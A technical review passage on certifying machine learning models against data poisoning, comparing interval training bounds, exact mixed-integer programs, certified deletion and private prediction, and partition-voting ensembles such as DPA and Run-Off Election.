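Flipped labels make this worse. A real flip changes only two entries of y, the old class from 1 to 0 and the new class from 0 to 1, but AGT lets every entry be 0 or 1, which widens all ten slopes by 1. Even on half-moons, a two-class toy problem like Two-Moons, five flipped labels per batch loosened the bounds about as much as small changes to the features of 200 examples.

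### How close do real attacks come?

A certificate limits the damage from every allowed attack, and any attack that someone carries out shows that at least that much damage is possible. The true worst case lies between the two. Sosnin and colleagues tried three simple attacks:

- On the electricity data, they altered 2,000 randomly chosen examples per batch by up to 0.02 to push selected weights in a chosen direction. The weights stayed close to their normal path, while the certified box was much larger.
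- They tried to stop the electricity model from learning one example by filling part of each batch with copies that had random labels. They also tried the reverse, adding correct copies so that the model learned it faster. Neither attack reached the certified limits.
- They labelled random Drusen scans as healthy. Accuracy fell significantly but stayed above the certified minimum.

The paper shows these gaps only in charts. We also can't use them to measure how loose the bounds are, because the attacks chose their examples at random and a better attack might do much more damage. To measure the looseness, we need to know the exact worst case.

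### Encoding a whole training run

Sosnin and colleagues describe a way to compute it in their 2025 paper, by writing the entire training run as a single mixed-integer program (MIP). The variables include the altered data, the activations, the gradients and a copy of the weights for every step. A variable sᵢ is 1 if the attacker alters example i and 0 otherwise. For changes of up to ε in the features, the constraints are

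xᵢ − εsᵢ ≤ altered xᵢ ≤ xᵢ + εsᵢ

sum of all sᵢ ≤ n

Further constraints describe each forward pass, backward pass and weight update. The solver then finds the lowest and highest final value of each weight.

This removes two sources of looseness in AGT's interval version. The attacker must choose one set of examples for the whole run, instead of a new set for each weight and each batch. A weight that appears several times in an update is also a single variable, so the dependency problem disappears. The encoding is exact for squared error and for the *hinge loss*, max(0, 1 − yŷ), where the label y is 1 or −1. It can't represent cross-entropy exactly.

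The constraints multiply weights by activations, and both are variables. One option is to give these products to a solver that can handle them. The other is to replace each product with linear limits, called a *McCormick envelope*. Suppose c = ab, with a in [a⁻, a⁺] and b in [b⁻, b⁺]. Neither a − a⁻ nor b − b⁻ can be negative, so their product can't be negative either. Multiplying it out gives the first of these limits, and the other combinations of endpoints give the rest:

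c ≥ a⁻b + ab⁻ − a⁻b⁻

c ≥ a⁺b + ab⁺ − a⁺b⁺

c ≤ a⁻b + ab⁺ − a⁻b⁺

c ≤ a⁺b + ab⁻ − a⁺b⁻

In the earlier two-layer example, an output weight in [0.9, 1.1] multiplies a hidden unit in [0.3, 0.7]. When the weight is 1 and the unit is 0.5, the envelope bounds their product between 0.48 and 0.52. Interval arithmetic gives [0.27, 0.77] whatever the two values are within their ranges. The envelope's error is at most a quarter of the product of the two interval widths, which is 0.02 here. The envelope works best when the solver starts with narrow intervals, which the team computes with interval arithmetic.

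The size of the program depends on the number of layers L, units per layer W, examples per batch B, training steps T, examples in the dataset N and features per example M. Ignoring constant factors:

| Products | Whole-number variables | Continuous variables | Constraints with products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | WLBT + N | W²LT + WLBT + NM | W²LT + WLBT |
| McCormick | WLBT + N | W²LBT + NM | 0 |

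The WLBT term arises because each ReLU needs an on-off variable for every example at every step. Even the household network, with only 50 hidden units, would require about 100 million of these variables for 205 batches of 10,000 examples. McCormick envelopes also need a new variable for each product of a weight and an activation in every example, so the W² term grows by a factor of B.

### Measuring the looseness

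The team tested the encoding on 128 half-moon points, using a linear classifier trained with hinge loss on cubic combinations of the two coordinates, which gave it ten weights. Training took 14 steps, and the attacker could flip one label. With only 128 possible flips, the team could retrain the model for each one and compare the results with the bounds.

The table gives the total width of the ten weight intervals. In two versions, the team let the whole-number variables take fractional values, which makes the program easier to solve in theory but also lets the attacker partly flip labels.

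| Method | Whole-number variables | Products | Total width | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | – | – | 339.7 | 2.2 seconds |
| Linear program | Fractions allowed | McCormick | 207.7 | 2.6 minutes |
| Quadratic program | Fractions allowed | Exact | 201.9 | 9.2 hours |
| Linear MIP | Kept | McCormick | 16.6 | 2.5 hours |
| Quadratic MIP | Kept | Exact | 15.3 | 54 minutes |

The quadratic MIP's intervals were exact, with a width of 15.3, because some label flip reached each end of every interval. Interval arithmetic gave a box 22 times as wide. McCormick envelopes added only 8% to the width, but allowing fractional values made the intervals about 13 times too wide.

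The exact box still certified slightly fewer predictions than the total that no flip could change, because it treats the weights as independent.

To make larger problems manageable, the team also split the run into windows. The solver handles a few steps exactly, encloses the resulting weights in a box and starts the next window from that box. With the quadratic MIP, the results were:

| Steps per window | Total width | Time |
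|---|---|---|
| 1 | 198.5 | 5 minutes |
| 3 | 79.0 | 15 hours |
| 5 | 52.2 | 15 hours |
| 7 | 65.1 | 19 hours |
| 14 (whole run) | 15.3 | 54 minutes |

Windows of seven steps did worse than windows of five, probably because each program had a one-hour limit and the solver returned a looser bound when time ran out. Solving the whole run at once was also much faster than using windows of three to seven steps. This is likely because the whole run starts from known weights, so the choice of which label to flip determines everything else. A later window starts from a box, so the solver must also consider all the weights inside it. On a larger problem, the program for the whole run might not fit in memory, and windows could be the only option.

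### Exact bounds for one step at a time

*MIBP-Cert* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2024) uses windows of a single step. The method, originally called BiCert, writes one forward pass, backward pass and weight update as an optimisation problem that represents products exactly. It minimises and maximises each updated weight, then uses the box formed by these bounds for the next step. Lorenz and colleagues chose this compromise because computing tight bounds on the final model is Σ₂ᴾ-hard, and so believed to be harder than solving NP-complete problems.

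A model with m weights needs 2m programs per step. The household network has about 650 weights and biases, so it would need about 1,300 programs at each of its 205 steps, and each program would cover a batch of 10,000 examples.

In the paper's illustration, a small ReLU network has two inputs that can each lie anywhere in [0, 2]. FullCert bounds the output by [−4, 2], while the exact program finds [−4, 0]. However, when we follow the example through the backward pass, both methods give the same interval for each of the six updated weights. The exact program's benefit comes in later steps, when the weights themselves are uncertain.

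In the one-weight model from the previous section, for example, a program that treats θ as one variable finds the exact range at every step, so the interval never diverges.

Lorenz and colleagues say that their method avoids the divergence that affects FullCert, and they report more stable training and higher certified accuracy for larger changes to the data. But with several weights, the boxes between steps can still grow when the true range shrinks. Suppose a model adds up three weights, which start equal and train on the input (1, 1, 1) with half the squared error and a learning rate of 0.1. The first weight's update is

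new w₁ = 0.9w₁ − 0.1w₂ − 0.1w₃ + 0.1 × target

In a real training run the three weights stay equal, so each step multiplies any existing difference between two runs by 0.7. A box lets the weights vary separately, so even an exact calculation of the step multiplies the width by 0.9 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 1.1. Interval arithmetic multiplies it by 1.3. Optimising one step at a time slows the growth in this example but doesn't stop it. In the half-moon test, one-step windows also gave a box 13 times as wide as the exact one.

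MIBP-Cert can describe more specific attackers because its constraints can link different examples, features and labels. For instance, they can limit the attacker to increasing a certain feature, or to altering examples from one class. They can also handle categories such as blood type, which have no meaningful "small change". The more precisely the owner can describe the possible errors, the smaller the set of datasets that the certificate has to cover.

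### Finding the exact worst case

Even the exact box for a whole run is not complete, because it includes combinations of weights that no allowed dataset produces. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, from February 2026, removes this last source of looseness by putting the test examples into the same program as the training run. The solver directly maximises the attacker's objective, such as the number of test errors, without first enclosing the weights in a box. If it finishes, the result is sound and complete for the given starting weights and order of the data.

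While it runs, the solver tracks the damage from the most damaging attack found so far, which is an actual poisoned dataset, and a proven upper limit on the damage from any attack. When the two are equal, the solver has found the exact worst case. If time runs out first, the limit is still a valid certificate, and the true worst case lies somewhere between the two values.

The experiments all used linear models, with a limit of one hour and eight processor threads per problem:

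| Dataset | Training examples | Features used | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris flowers, two species | 80 | 4 | Replace 8 examples |
| Diabetes progression | 320 | 10 | Change 50 labels by up to 0.5 |
| Half-moons | 100 | 9 | Flip up to n labels |

The team tested ways of speeding up the solver on the Iris model, which trained for 16 steps. The program must be given limits on the model's output for each test example in advance, and loose limits weaken the certificate. Computing tight limits would take two extra programs per test example, so the team introduced one artificial test point that can stand for any of the real ones. Two programs then cover them all. The team also kept the replaced examples separate from the clean ones, so that the clean ones retained their tighter bounds.

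These changes made the certificate improve faster but hardly helped the solver find attacks. The team therefore added a local search that swaps a few poisoned examples for clean ones, retrains many models in parallel and passes any stronger attack to the solver.

On the diabetes data, the worst attack made the training loss oscillate instead of settling. On the half-moons data, the solver found the exact worst case for up to five flipped labels. From six flips on, it ran out of time and gave only a sound bound. Five flips is not far beyond what brute force can do. There are about 4.1 million ways to flip up to four of 100 labels, few enough for the local search to try them all, and another 75 million ways to flip exactly five.

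(As printed, the slope of the hinge loss is zero for every example labelled 0, which would mean that the model learns nothing from one of the two classes. The correct slope follows from the loss given just before it, so this is probably a misprint.)

The earlier incomplete methods gave 0% certified accuracy in all these settings, whereas the new method gave informative guarantees. The paper attributes the earlier methods' failure to the small datasets, in which each altered example has a large influence. Interval bounds need large datasets to be informative, but exact programs can handle only small ones, so nobody has measured how much of the gap in the retinal-scan or steering tests comes from looseness in the bounds and how much an optimal attacker could exploit.

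## What do training bounds prove about deletion and privacy?

Training bounds are also useful when there is no attacker. A user might withdraw their data, or a company might want to answer queries with a model without revealing whose records it was trained on. Both cases depend on how much a few training examples can affect a prediction, which AGT's weight box bounds.

### Predictions that survive deletion

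Sosnin and colleagues call a prediction *certified stable* if every network in the box makes it. If the box contains all the weights reachable after removing up to n training examples, retraining would leave the prediction unchanged whichever of those examples were removed, though the prediction may still be wrong.

Suppose the four gradients from the earlier batch, −3, −1, 0 and 2, belong to the neuron y = wx, which starts at w = 1 and takes one step with a learning rate of 0.1. Training on all four examples gives a new weight of 1.05. Deleting any one example gives a weight in [0.967, 1.133], so at x = 2 the output lies in [1.93, 2.27]. If an output above 1.5 means "yes", the answer "yes" is certified stable.

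AGT's usual assumptions apply, so "retraining" here means repeating the same run, with gaps in the batches where the deleted examples were.

### Stability and unlearning

*Machine unlearning* tries to remove the influence of particular examples from a trained model, partly because EU law gives people a "right to be forgotten". There are several established approaches:

- *Exact unlearning* produces the model that training from scratch without those examples would have produced.
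- *Certified unlearning* gives a statistical guarantee. *An Introduction to Machine Unlearning* (2022) describes it as a limit, e^ε, on how well anyone can distinguish the updated model from a retrained one. Methods typically add random noise to the loss or to the updated weights, according to *Beyond Uniform Deletion* (2025).
- *SISA* (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training) splits the data into parts and trains a separate model on each. When someone asks for deletion, the owner partly retrains only the model that used that person's data.

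A stability certificate does not remove an example's influence from the weights. If the owner deletes the example with gradient −3 and retrains, the weight becomes 0.967. Without retraining, it stays at 1.05, and anyone who knows the other three examples and the training settings can work out the deleted example's gradient. They can calculate from the weight that the four gradients added up to −2. The other three add up to 1, so the missing one was −3.

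Sosnin and colleagues acknowledge that their method is neither exact nor approximate unlearning. They suggest using it to keep a system online while retraining is pending. In a SISA system with ten models, about 29 deletion requests at random are enough to reach every model, so an attacker could take the whole system offline. If each model could tolerate 50 requests, the attacker would need about 630. (Wicker, Sosnin and colleagues (2024), in *Certification for Differentially Private Prediction in Gradient-Based Training*, estimate that the number grows like kd log(kd) for d models that each tolerate k requests. This is too high when k is large, because the requests then spread almost evenly over the models.)

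Sosnin and colleagues also say that such a system could stay online "with no risk to user data privacy" if every query has a certificate. That is too strong, because a system that answers only certified queries still uses the deleted data to decide which ones to answer.

### Deletion experiments

Deletion gave the tightest bounds of the four threat models that Sosnin and colleagues compared on 3,000 half-moon points, because the attacker can't introduce any new gradients. The 2024 paper tested deletion on larger problems, again with a limit for each batch:

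- On 3,000 points from two overlapping clusters, most predictions were stable for fewer than 150 deletions.
- On the retinal scans, with batches of 5,000, the method could certify up to five times as many deletions as substitutions. Stronger gradient clipping certified more predictions but made the model less accurate on the new disease, where accuracy ranged from about 60% to 86%.
- For film reviews from IMDb, GPT-2 turned each review into 768 numbers, and a network with 100 hidden units learned to tell positive reviews from negative ones. Accuracy reached almost 80%. Some predictions were stable for up to 50 substitutions in a batch of 20,000, and for about twice as many deletions. The certificates weakened as training continued.
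- For credit card defaults, the data contained about 5.5 million American Express records. With a limit of 50 examples, a four-layer network needed batches of over a million to keep 95% of test predictions stable.

### Differential privacy

*Differential privacy* limits what anyone can learn about a single training example from the information that the owner releases. A randomised procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one example and any set S of possible outputs,

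P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in S) + δ

A smaller ε, or *privacy budget*, gives more privacy. At ε = 0.1, changing one person's data can make an output at most 10.5% more likely, while at ε = 1 it can make it up to 2.7 times as likely. The second number, δ, allows a small probability of failure, and privacy with δ = 0 is called *pure*.

*Private training* adds the noise during training. The standard method, DP-SGD, clips each example's gradient and adds noise at every step. The owner can then publish the weights or answer any number of queries. *Private prediction* trains an ordinary model, keeps its weights secret and adds noise to each answer. Every answer uses some of the privacy budget, so 100 answers at ε = 0.1 have a total ε of 10 under the simplest accounting.

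Dwork, McSherry and colleagues (2016), in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*, add random noise to the true answer, scaled to how much one example can change that answer. The *global sensitivity* is the largest change between any two datasets that differ in one example. For a yes-or-no prediction, written as 1 or 0, it is 1. Adding Laplace noise with scale 1/ε to the prediction and answering "yes" if the result is above 0.5 gives pure privacy. At ε = 1, this reverses the model's answer 30% of the time.

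Most predictions don't depend so heavily on one example. The *local sensitivity* is the largest change that replacing one example in the *actual* dataset can cause, and it is often 0. But the owner can't set the noise from it directly. Suppose three datasets each differ from the next by one example, and the models trained on them predict "yes", "yes" and "no". The first dataset has a local sensitivity of 0, so the owner would add no noise and always answer "yes". The second has a local sensitivity of 1, so the owner's noisy answer would sometimes be "no", which would prove that the owner doesn't have the first dataset.

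Nissim, Raskhodnikova and Smith (2011), in *Smooth Sensitivity and Sampling in Private Data Analysis*, solve this problem with *smooth sensitivity*:

SS(D) = largest value, over n = 0, 1, 2, …, of e^(−βn) × Aₙ(D)

where Aₙ(D) is the highest local sensitivity of any dataset within n substitutions of D. Changing one example can change SS by a factor of at most e^β, so the amount of noise reveals little. With β = ε/6, adding noise from a Cauchy distribution with scale 6 × SS/ε gives pure ε-differential privacy.

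### From stable predictions to less noise

Nobody can compute smooth sensitivity exactly for a realistic neural network, but weight boxes give an upper bound:

1. Run AGT for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, allowing n substituted examples each time.
2. For a query x, find the largest n for which every network in the box gives the same answer. Call it n′.
3. Any dataset within n′ − 1 substitutions of D has a local sensitivity of 0, because replacing one more example still leaves it within n′ substitutions.
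4. The first term that might not be zero is therefore the one for n′. Local sensitivity is at most 1, so SS ≤ e^(−βn′).
5. Add Cauchy noise with scale 6e^(−βn′)/ε and answer "yes" if the result is above 0.5.

For ε = 1:

| Certified substitutions, n′ | Bound on smooth sensitivity | Scale of the noise | Chance of reversing the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 6 | 47% |
| 10 | 0.19 | 1.1 | 37% |
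| 20 | 0.036 | 0.21 | 13% |
| 30 | 0.0067 | 0.040 | 2.6% |
| 50 | 0.00024 | 0.0014 | 0.09% |

The Laplace method reverses 30% of answers, so the certificate helps only if it covers at least 13 substitutions. At ε = 0.1 it would have to cover about 134. The Cauchy distribution does so badly without a strong certificate because it has a larger scale and much heavier tails.

### Why the tested numbers can't have gaps

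Each value of n needs its own AGT run, so Wicker and colleagues recommend testing about ten values, spaced more closely when n is small. Sosnin and colleagues also use a fixed set of values, and say that one can use any upper bound on smooth sensitivity to set the noise.

But the upper bound must itself be smooth, and skipping values of n breaks this condition. Suppose the owner tests only n = 10 and n = 50. One dataset passes at 50. A neighbouring dataset would pass at 49 but fails at 50, so the owner has to use the result for 10. At ε = 1, 0.09% of answers are reversed for the first dataset and 37% for the second. The ratio is about 400, but the privacy guarantee allows at most 2.7.

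Ghitu and Wicker (2026) state the smoothness condition in *Certification-Based Differentially Private Learning*, but they fill each gap between tested values with the bound for the next larger tested value, which leaves the same jump in this example. Testing every whole number up to some maximum avoids the problem for interval bounds, because changing one example can then lower n′ by at most 1.

The 2024 paper also uses a different formula, e^(−2β(n′+1)), which lets one changed example alter the noise scale by a factor of e^(2β), more than the privacy theorem allows. If the reported accuracy results used this formula, the theorem doesn't guarantee their stated privacy budgets. The budgets may still hold, because changing the scale of Cauchy noise by a factor of e^(2β), here e^(ε/3), can't by itself change the probability of any answer by more than that factor.

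Some evidence suggests that the experiments used the 2024 formula. On the half-moons data, Sosnin and colleagues tested every n from 1 to 15 at ε = 2 and reported bounds several orders of magnitude below the global sensitivity. Their own theorem allows at most an e⁵ reduction, or about 150-fold, while the 2024 formula would allow about 43,000-fold.

### Private-prediction results

The main experiments used the two clusters, the retinal scans and the film reviews. Setting the noise from the certificates kept accuracy close to the noiseless model's at privacy budgets (ε) up to ten times smaller than the Laplace method needed. On the scans, the Laplace method's accuracy fell rapidly towards 50% as ε decreased. The gains were largest where the classes were well separated or the dataset was large.

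These gains are uncertain because the privacy accounting may contain errors, and the Laplace method is also a weak baseline for yes-or-no answers. *Randomised response* reverses the answer with probability 1/(1 + e^ε), which also gives pure privacy. At ε = 1 it reverses 27% of answers, compared with 30% for the Laplace method. At large privacy budgets, it needs little more than half the ε to match the Laplace method's accuracy.

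These experiments also didn't compare the method with private training, which Wicker and colleagues acknowledge usually works better in practice than private prediction. Nor did they compare it with *subsample-and-aggregate* methods, which train separate models on separate parts of the data and add noise to their combined answer.

Ghitu and Wicker make both comparisons. For private prediction, they extend the method to numerical outputs by bounding the largest gap between an output from the box for n substitutions and one from the box for n + 1. They tested this on California house prices and compared it with PATE, a well-known subsample-and-aggregate method. At ε = 1 with pure privacy, training one model on all the data gave an error 4.5 times lower than using noise based on global sensitivity did, but PATE did better. When they allowed δ = 0.00001, combining PATE with AGT was most accurate.

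### Releasing the certificate or the weights

The privacy guarantee covers only the noisy answer. If the owner also publishes n′, it might be 20 for one dataset and 19 for its neighbour, so anyone who sees it could tell the two apart with certainty. Publishing the scale of the noise would reveal the same information. Wicker and colleagues call a stable prediction a local certificate of "ε = 0 privacy", but releasing such predictions without noise is what failed in the example with three datasets. They also calculate a smaller ε for individual predictions with fixed noise. Those values depend on the training data too, so publishing them could reveal something about it.

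Publishing the weights would reveal even more. In the deletion example, the prediction stayed the same whichever training point was missing, but the exact weight revealed the deleted gradient.

To release weights safely, the owner has to add noise to them. Ghitu and Wicker's *Abstract Gradient Sampling* (AGS) sets this noise from the weight boxes. It adds up the possible changes in all the weights, so the noise grows with the size of the model. For pure privacy, β also has to be at most ε/(6p) for a model with p weights. With 45 weights that is ε/270, so certificates for larger n reduce the noise very slowly.

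Ghitu and Wicker therefore tested AGS mainly on small linear models. One classified the digits 0 to 4 from MNIST using 45 weights, and another classified film reviews. Both used only eight features computed from each input. With pure differential privacy, AGS matched the accuracy of a non-private model at ε = 15 for the digits and ε = 5 for the reviews. DP-SGD with well-chosen settings matched it at ε = 1 on both tasks.

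AGS beat PATE at ε = 2 and above, except on the digits with pure privacy. It also beat DP-SGD in some tests where both methods used the same batch size and learning rate, but an owner who can tune DP-SGD has no reason to restrict it this way. In a test on 62,349 sentences from film reviews, the best method was usually to fine-tune a language model privately with LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains small additions to them. Adding an AGS classifier to the fine-tuned model helped when only 10,000 sentences were available.

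## How do training bounds compare with voting over data partitions?

Training separate models on separate parts of the data, as PATE does for privacy, can also protect against poisoning, because an altered example affects only the models that trained on it. The owner only has to assume that the attacker controls all the affected models' votes and check that the other models still outvote them, without bounding the affected models' weights.

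### The voting certificate

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, turned this idea into a certificate for neural networks. Their method, DPA, works as follows:

1. A fixed rule assigns each training example to one of k parts, using only the example's own contents. For images, the rule adds up the pixel values, divides by k and uses the remainder.
2. A separate model trains on each part.
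3. To classify an input, every model votes, and the class with the most votes wins. In a tie, the class with the lower number wins.

Suppose 620 of 1,000 models vote "cat", 300 vote "dog" and 80 vote for other classes. By altering one part, an attacker can at best turn a vote for "cat" into a vote for "dog", which shrinks the gap of 320 by two. After 159 altered parts, the worst possible result is 461 to 459, so "cat" still wins. With 160, the attacker could force a tie. In general,

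safe number of altered parts = (winner's votes − runner-up's votes − t) / 2, rounded down

where t is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 otherwise. The argument doesn't depend on what the attacker puts into the altered parts, so the models don't need gradient clipping.

The assignment rule must depend only on the example itself. If the owner assigned examples to parts in turn, one extra example at the start would push all the later ones into different parts and could affect every model. Training must also produce the same model whenever a part stays the same. Levine and Feizi therefore sort each part before training and fix the random seeds. They also rescale the images using averages from each part alone, because averages over the whole dataset would let one altered image affect every model.

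The number of altered examples that the certificate covers depends on how many parts each change can affect:

| Change | Parts affected, at most | Changes covered in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Insert an example | 1 | 159 |
| Delete an example | 1 | 159 |
| Alter or replace an example | 2 | 79 |
| Change a label, if the rule ignores labels | 1 | 159 |

An altered example can count twice because the rule may send the new version to a different part.

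With k models, the certificate can never cover more than k/2 changes. More parts raise this limit, but each model then has less data to learn from. The last column of the table gives the number of insertions or deletions that Levine and Feizi could certify for at least half of the test images:

| Dataset | Parts | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
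| MNIST | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| Traffic signs | 100 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

This method works very well on handwritten digits. With 3,000 parts, each MNIST model is trained on only about 20 images and is wrong half the time, but the models make different mistakes, so the vote is usually right. On CIFAR-10, going from 50 parts to 250 lowered both the accuracy and the typical certificate.

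If the attacker can change only labels, the images can be trusted, so all the models can share features learned from the whole unlabelled dataset. This version, SS-DPA, certified half of the MNIST test images against 645 changed labels and half of the CIFAR-10 test images against 392. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 89.0% even with the training data split into 1,000 parts.

### Finite Aggregation and Run-Off Election

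DPA assumes the worst case, in which every model whose training data the attacker alters had been voting for the winner. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) makes this case harder to achieve by giving each example to several models. It splits the data into kd small groups and sends each group to d of kd models, so each model still trains on about 1/k of the data.

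Suppose an example goes to four models, which vote "cat", "cat", "dog" and "bird". If the attacker makes all four vote "dog", each "cat" vote shifts the gap between cats and dogs by two, the "bird" vote shifts it by one, and the "dog" vote doesn't shift it. The total shift is 5, compared with 8 if all four models had originally voted "cat". The attacker can choose the most damaging groups, but there may be few groups whose models all vote for the winner.

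On CIFAR-10 with k = 50 and ten insertions or deletions, this raised the share of images with a certified correct answer from 46.4% to 50.3%, but required 32 times as many models. The largest gains on the three datasets were between 3 and 5 percentage points.

*Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) also uses the votes for classes outside the top two, which DPA wastes. After the first vote, every model chooses between the top two classes by picking the one with the higher logit. In the earlier example, if 60 of the 80 remaining models prefer "cat", the run-off ends 680 to 320, and an attacker must alter at least 180 parts to reverse it. If all 80 prefer "dog", 120 would be enough. The attacker could also keep "cat" out of the top two or change which class it faces in the run-off, so the certificate uses whichever route needs the fewest changes.

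The run-off needs no extra training. It raised DPA's certified accuracy by up to 4.7 points on MNIST and by just over 3 on the other two datasets. With 250 parts on CIFAR-10, the models took about 3 hours to train, compared with 47 hours for Finite Aggregation with d = 16.

The largest reported gain came from training several models on each part of the data with different random seeds and averaging their logits. With 32 models per part and a run-off, this certified 47.6% of CIFAR-10 images against 20 changes, while Finite Aggregation certified 19.9%. The run-off added at most 3.7 points on that dataset, so most of the gain came from the averaging. With 16 models per part, the result was 27.5%. On traffic signs, doubling from 16 to 32 models improved the results by less than half a point, so the jump on CIFAR-10 needs independent confirmation.

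Voting schemes may have little room to improve. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a learner needs n clean examples to predict correctly, no defence can tolerate more than roughly N/n poisoned examples in a dataset of N. Splitting the data into N/n parts and taking a vote comes within a constant factor of this limit, provided the models learn as efficiently as possible. The conjecture is unproven in general, and a constant factor can make a large difference in practice.

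### Changed labels on MNIST

Sosnin and colleagues compared AGT with partition voting on MNIST, assuming an attacker who could change only labels. They reduced each image to 32 features with principal component analysis, a standard way to compress data without using labels. For the other methods, they copied curves from the original papers. AGT did not beat the 3,000-model partition ensemble at any number of changed labels.

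They also included *randomized smoothing*, which predicts by averaging over many noisy versions of the data. The 2020 method they used, by Rosenfeld and others, flips each training label with a fixed probability. It applies only to linear classifiers, for which it can calculate the average without training many models. AGT beat this method only when the attacker could change a small number of labels.

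The curve labelled DPA seems to come from SS-DPA, because the chart that Sosnin and colleagues cite shows that version. SS-DPA's features come from a neural network trained to recognise how far an image had been rotated, and they may be better than 32 principal components. The comparison therefore tests different features as well as different certificates. AGT is also at a disadvantage on MNIST's ten classes because its bounds for cross-entropy are loose.

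AGT's bounds may be much too pessimistic, so its weaker results don't show that a single model is more fragile than an ensemble. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) tested this with models whose exact robustness can be computed. It relies on the result that an infinitely wide network behaves like a *kernel method*, which predicts from the similarity between a new input and each training example. For these networks, the similarity measure is called the *neural tangent kernel*.

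With a suitable training setting, every example gets equal weight, and a two-class prediction depends only on the sign of

sum over training examples of (label, 1 or −1) × (similarity to the new input)

The worst attack is then easy to find, because it changes the labels of the largest contributors first. Suppose five examples contribute 3, 3, 2, 1 and −1, for a total of 8. Changing the label of one of the largest contributors turns its 3 into −3 and lowers the total to 2. Changing the label of the other lowers the total to −4 and reverses the prediction, so the attacker needs to change at least two labels.

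On CIFAR-10, a single model of this kind had some certified accuracy even when the attacker could change up to 1,000 labels, or 2% of the data. SS-DPA with 1,000 parts can't certify any prediction against more than 500 changed labels. In several tests, single models trained on all the data had much higher certified accuracy than partition ensembles of the same type of model. Splitting the data can therefore lose robustness that a tight enough training bound would certify.

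These certificates are exact only for infinitely wide networks. If a real network's narrowest layer has w units, the difference between its output and that of an infinitely wide network shrinks roughly like ln(w)/√w, so going from 1,000 units to a million reduces the difference by a factor of only about 16. Gosch and others used the same approach in 2024 to certify graph neural networks, which classify linked items such as web pages. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* notes the same limitation in later work on label poisoning in graph networks. One of these methods, LabelCert, can also handle only a few hundred training points, whereas the 2026 method avoids LabelCert's most computationally demanding step.

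### Small changes to every example

Voting certificates give no guarantee when every example may be slightly altered, for instance by a faulty sensor that shifts every measurement or an attacker who adds a faint pattern to every image. Every partition could then contain altered examples, so the certificate would have to cover the case where the attacker controls every vote.

The earlier one-weight model, f(x, θ) = θx, shows the difference. With the same starting weight, loss and learning rate as before, it now trains for ten steps on five examples, all with x = 1 and y = 1. An output above 0.5 at x = 1 means "yes". For the vote, suppose each example also has a record number, which the rule uses to put one example in each of five parts. All five models vote "yes".

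| What the attacker can do | AGT, one model | Vote of five models |
|---|---|---|
| Move every label by up to 0.01 | Weight in [0.84, 0.94], so "yes" is certified | All five votes could change, so nothing is certified |
| Replace one example with anything | Lower end of the weight never exceeds 0.31, so nothing is certified | At worst 3 to 2, so "yes" is certified |

In the first row, each of the five models would move by less than 0.01, but the voting certificate cannot take this into account. In the second row, AGT clips gradients at 2. Replacing one example cannot change the model's output to "no" after ten steps, but the interval grows too wide to prove it. Clipping at 0.5 slows training and lets AGT certify "yes" after 17 steps.

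Some of AGT's informative bounds on the electricity data were for attacks of the first kind. Voting suits attacks of the second kind, as it works equally well whether a poisoned example differs from the original by one pixel or is pure noise.

### Costs and assumptions

Partition voting certifies an ensemble built to be robust. Unlike AGT, it can't certify a single model trained on the whole dataset.

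| | AGT | Partition voting |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on altered examples | Per batch | Per dataset |
| Order of the data | Fixed | Irrelevant |
| Models to store | 1, plus its weight box | Up to thousands |
| Work per query | About four ordinary runs with IBP | One run of every model |
| Main loss of accuracy | Clipping, large batches and short training | Training on small parts |

The voting certificate makes fewer assumptions about retraining. If a user withdraws an example, the owner can retrain the affected model on the remaining examples, in sorted order, and the certificate still applies. AGT requires retraining to leave a gap in the batch where the example was.

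Each model trains quickly because it has so little data. By Levine and Feizi's figures, the 3,000 MNIST models took about 13.5 hours in total on one graphics processor, and many can train in parallel. A more lasting drawback is that every query must go through all 3,000 models. Sosnin and colleagues also point out that the owner may need far more data than one good classifier requires. The CIFAR-10 results support this, since 50,000 images weren't enough to train 250 models adequately.

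Both methods certify each test input separately, although an attacker might need different poisoned examples to change different predictions. For a single insertion or deletion, Wang, Levine and Feizi worked out which test images each possible change could affect. This raised certified accuracy by less than one percentage point on all three datasets, but the difference could be larger for attacks with many poisoned examples.

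*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains that partition methods can handle backdoor attacks if the trigger would fail without poisoned training data, so Sosnin and colleagues' claim that they can't is too strong. Suppose an attacker puts a sticker on a stop sign. The model's owner can count the votes for the image with the sticker, and the certificate shows whether poisoning could have changed the result. It doesn't show that clean models would have voted correctly, or cover stickers that the owner hasn't tried. AGT can cover a range of triggers at once, if they are faint enough.

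### Certifying each voter

Sosnin and colleagues describe the two approaches as complementary. DPA assumes that one altered example can change a model's vote, but for many models it takes more than one. Suppose ten models vote 7 to 3 and the runner-up wins ties. Changing two votes would produce a tie, so DPA guarantees the result against only one changed label. If a training bound proves that each of the seven winning votes can survive 29 changed labels, an attacker needs at least 30 for each of two models, or 60 in total, so the result is safe against 59.

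Mohgaonkar and colleagues' *EnsembleCert* does this calculation when the models differ in robustness. Finding the fewest altered training examples that could change the vote's outcome is a version of the knapsack problem that EnsembleCert solves in polynomial time. It accepts certificates from AGT, randomized smoothing or its own kernel method. AGT's certificates assume a limit on altered examples per batch, which holds here because a part with at most n altered examples can't have more than n in any batch.

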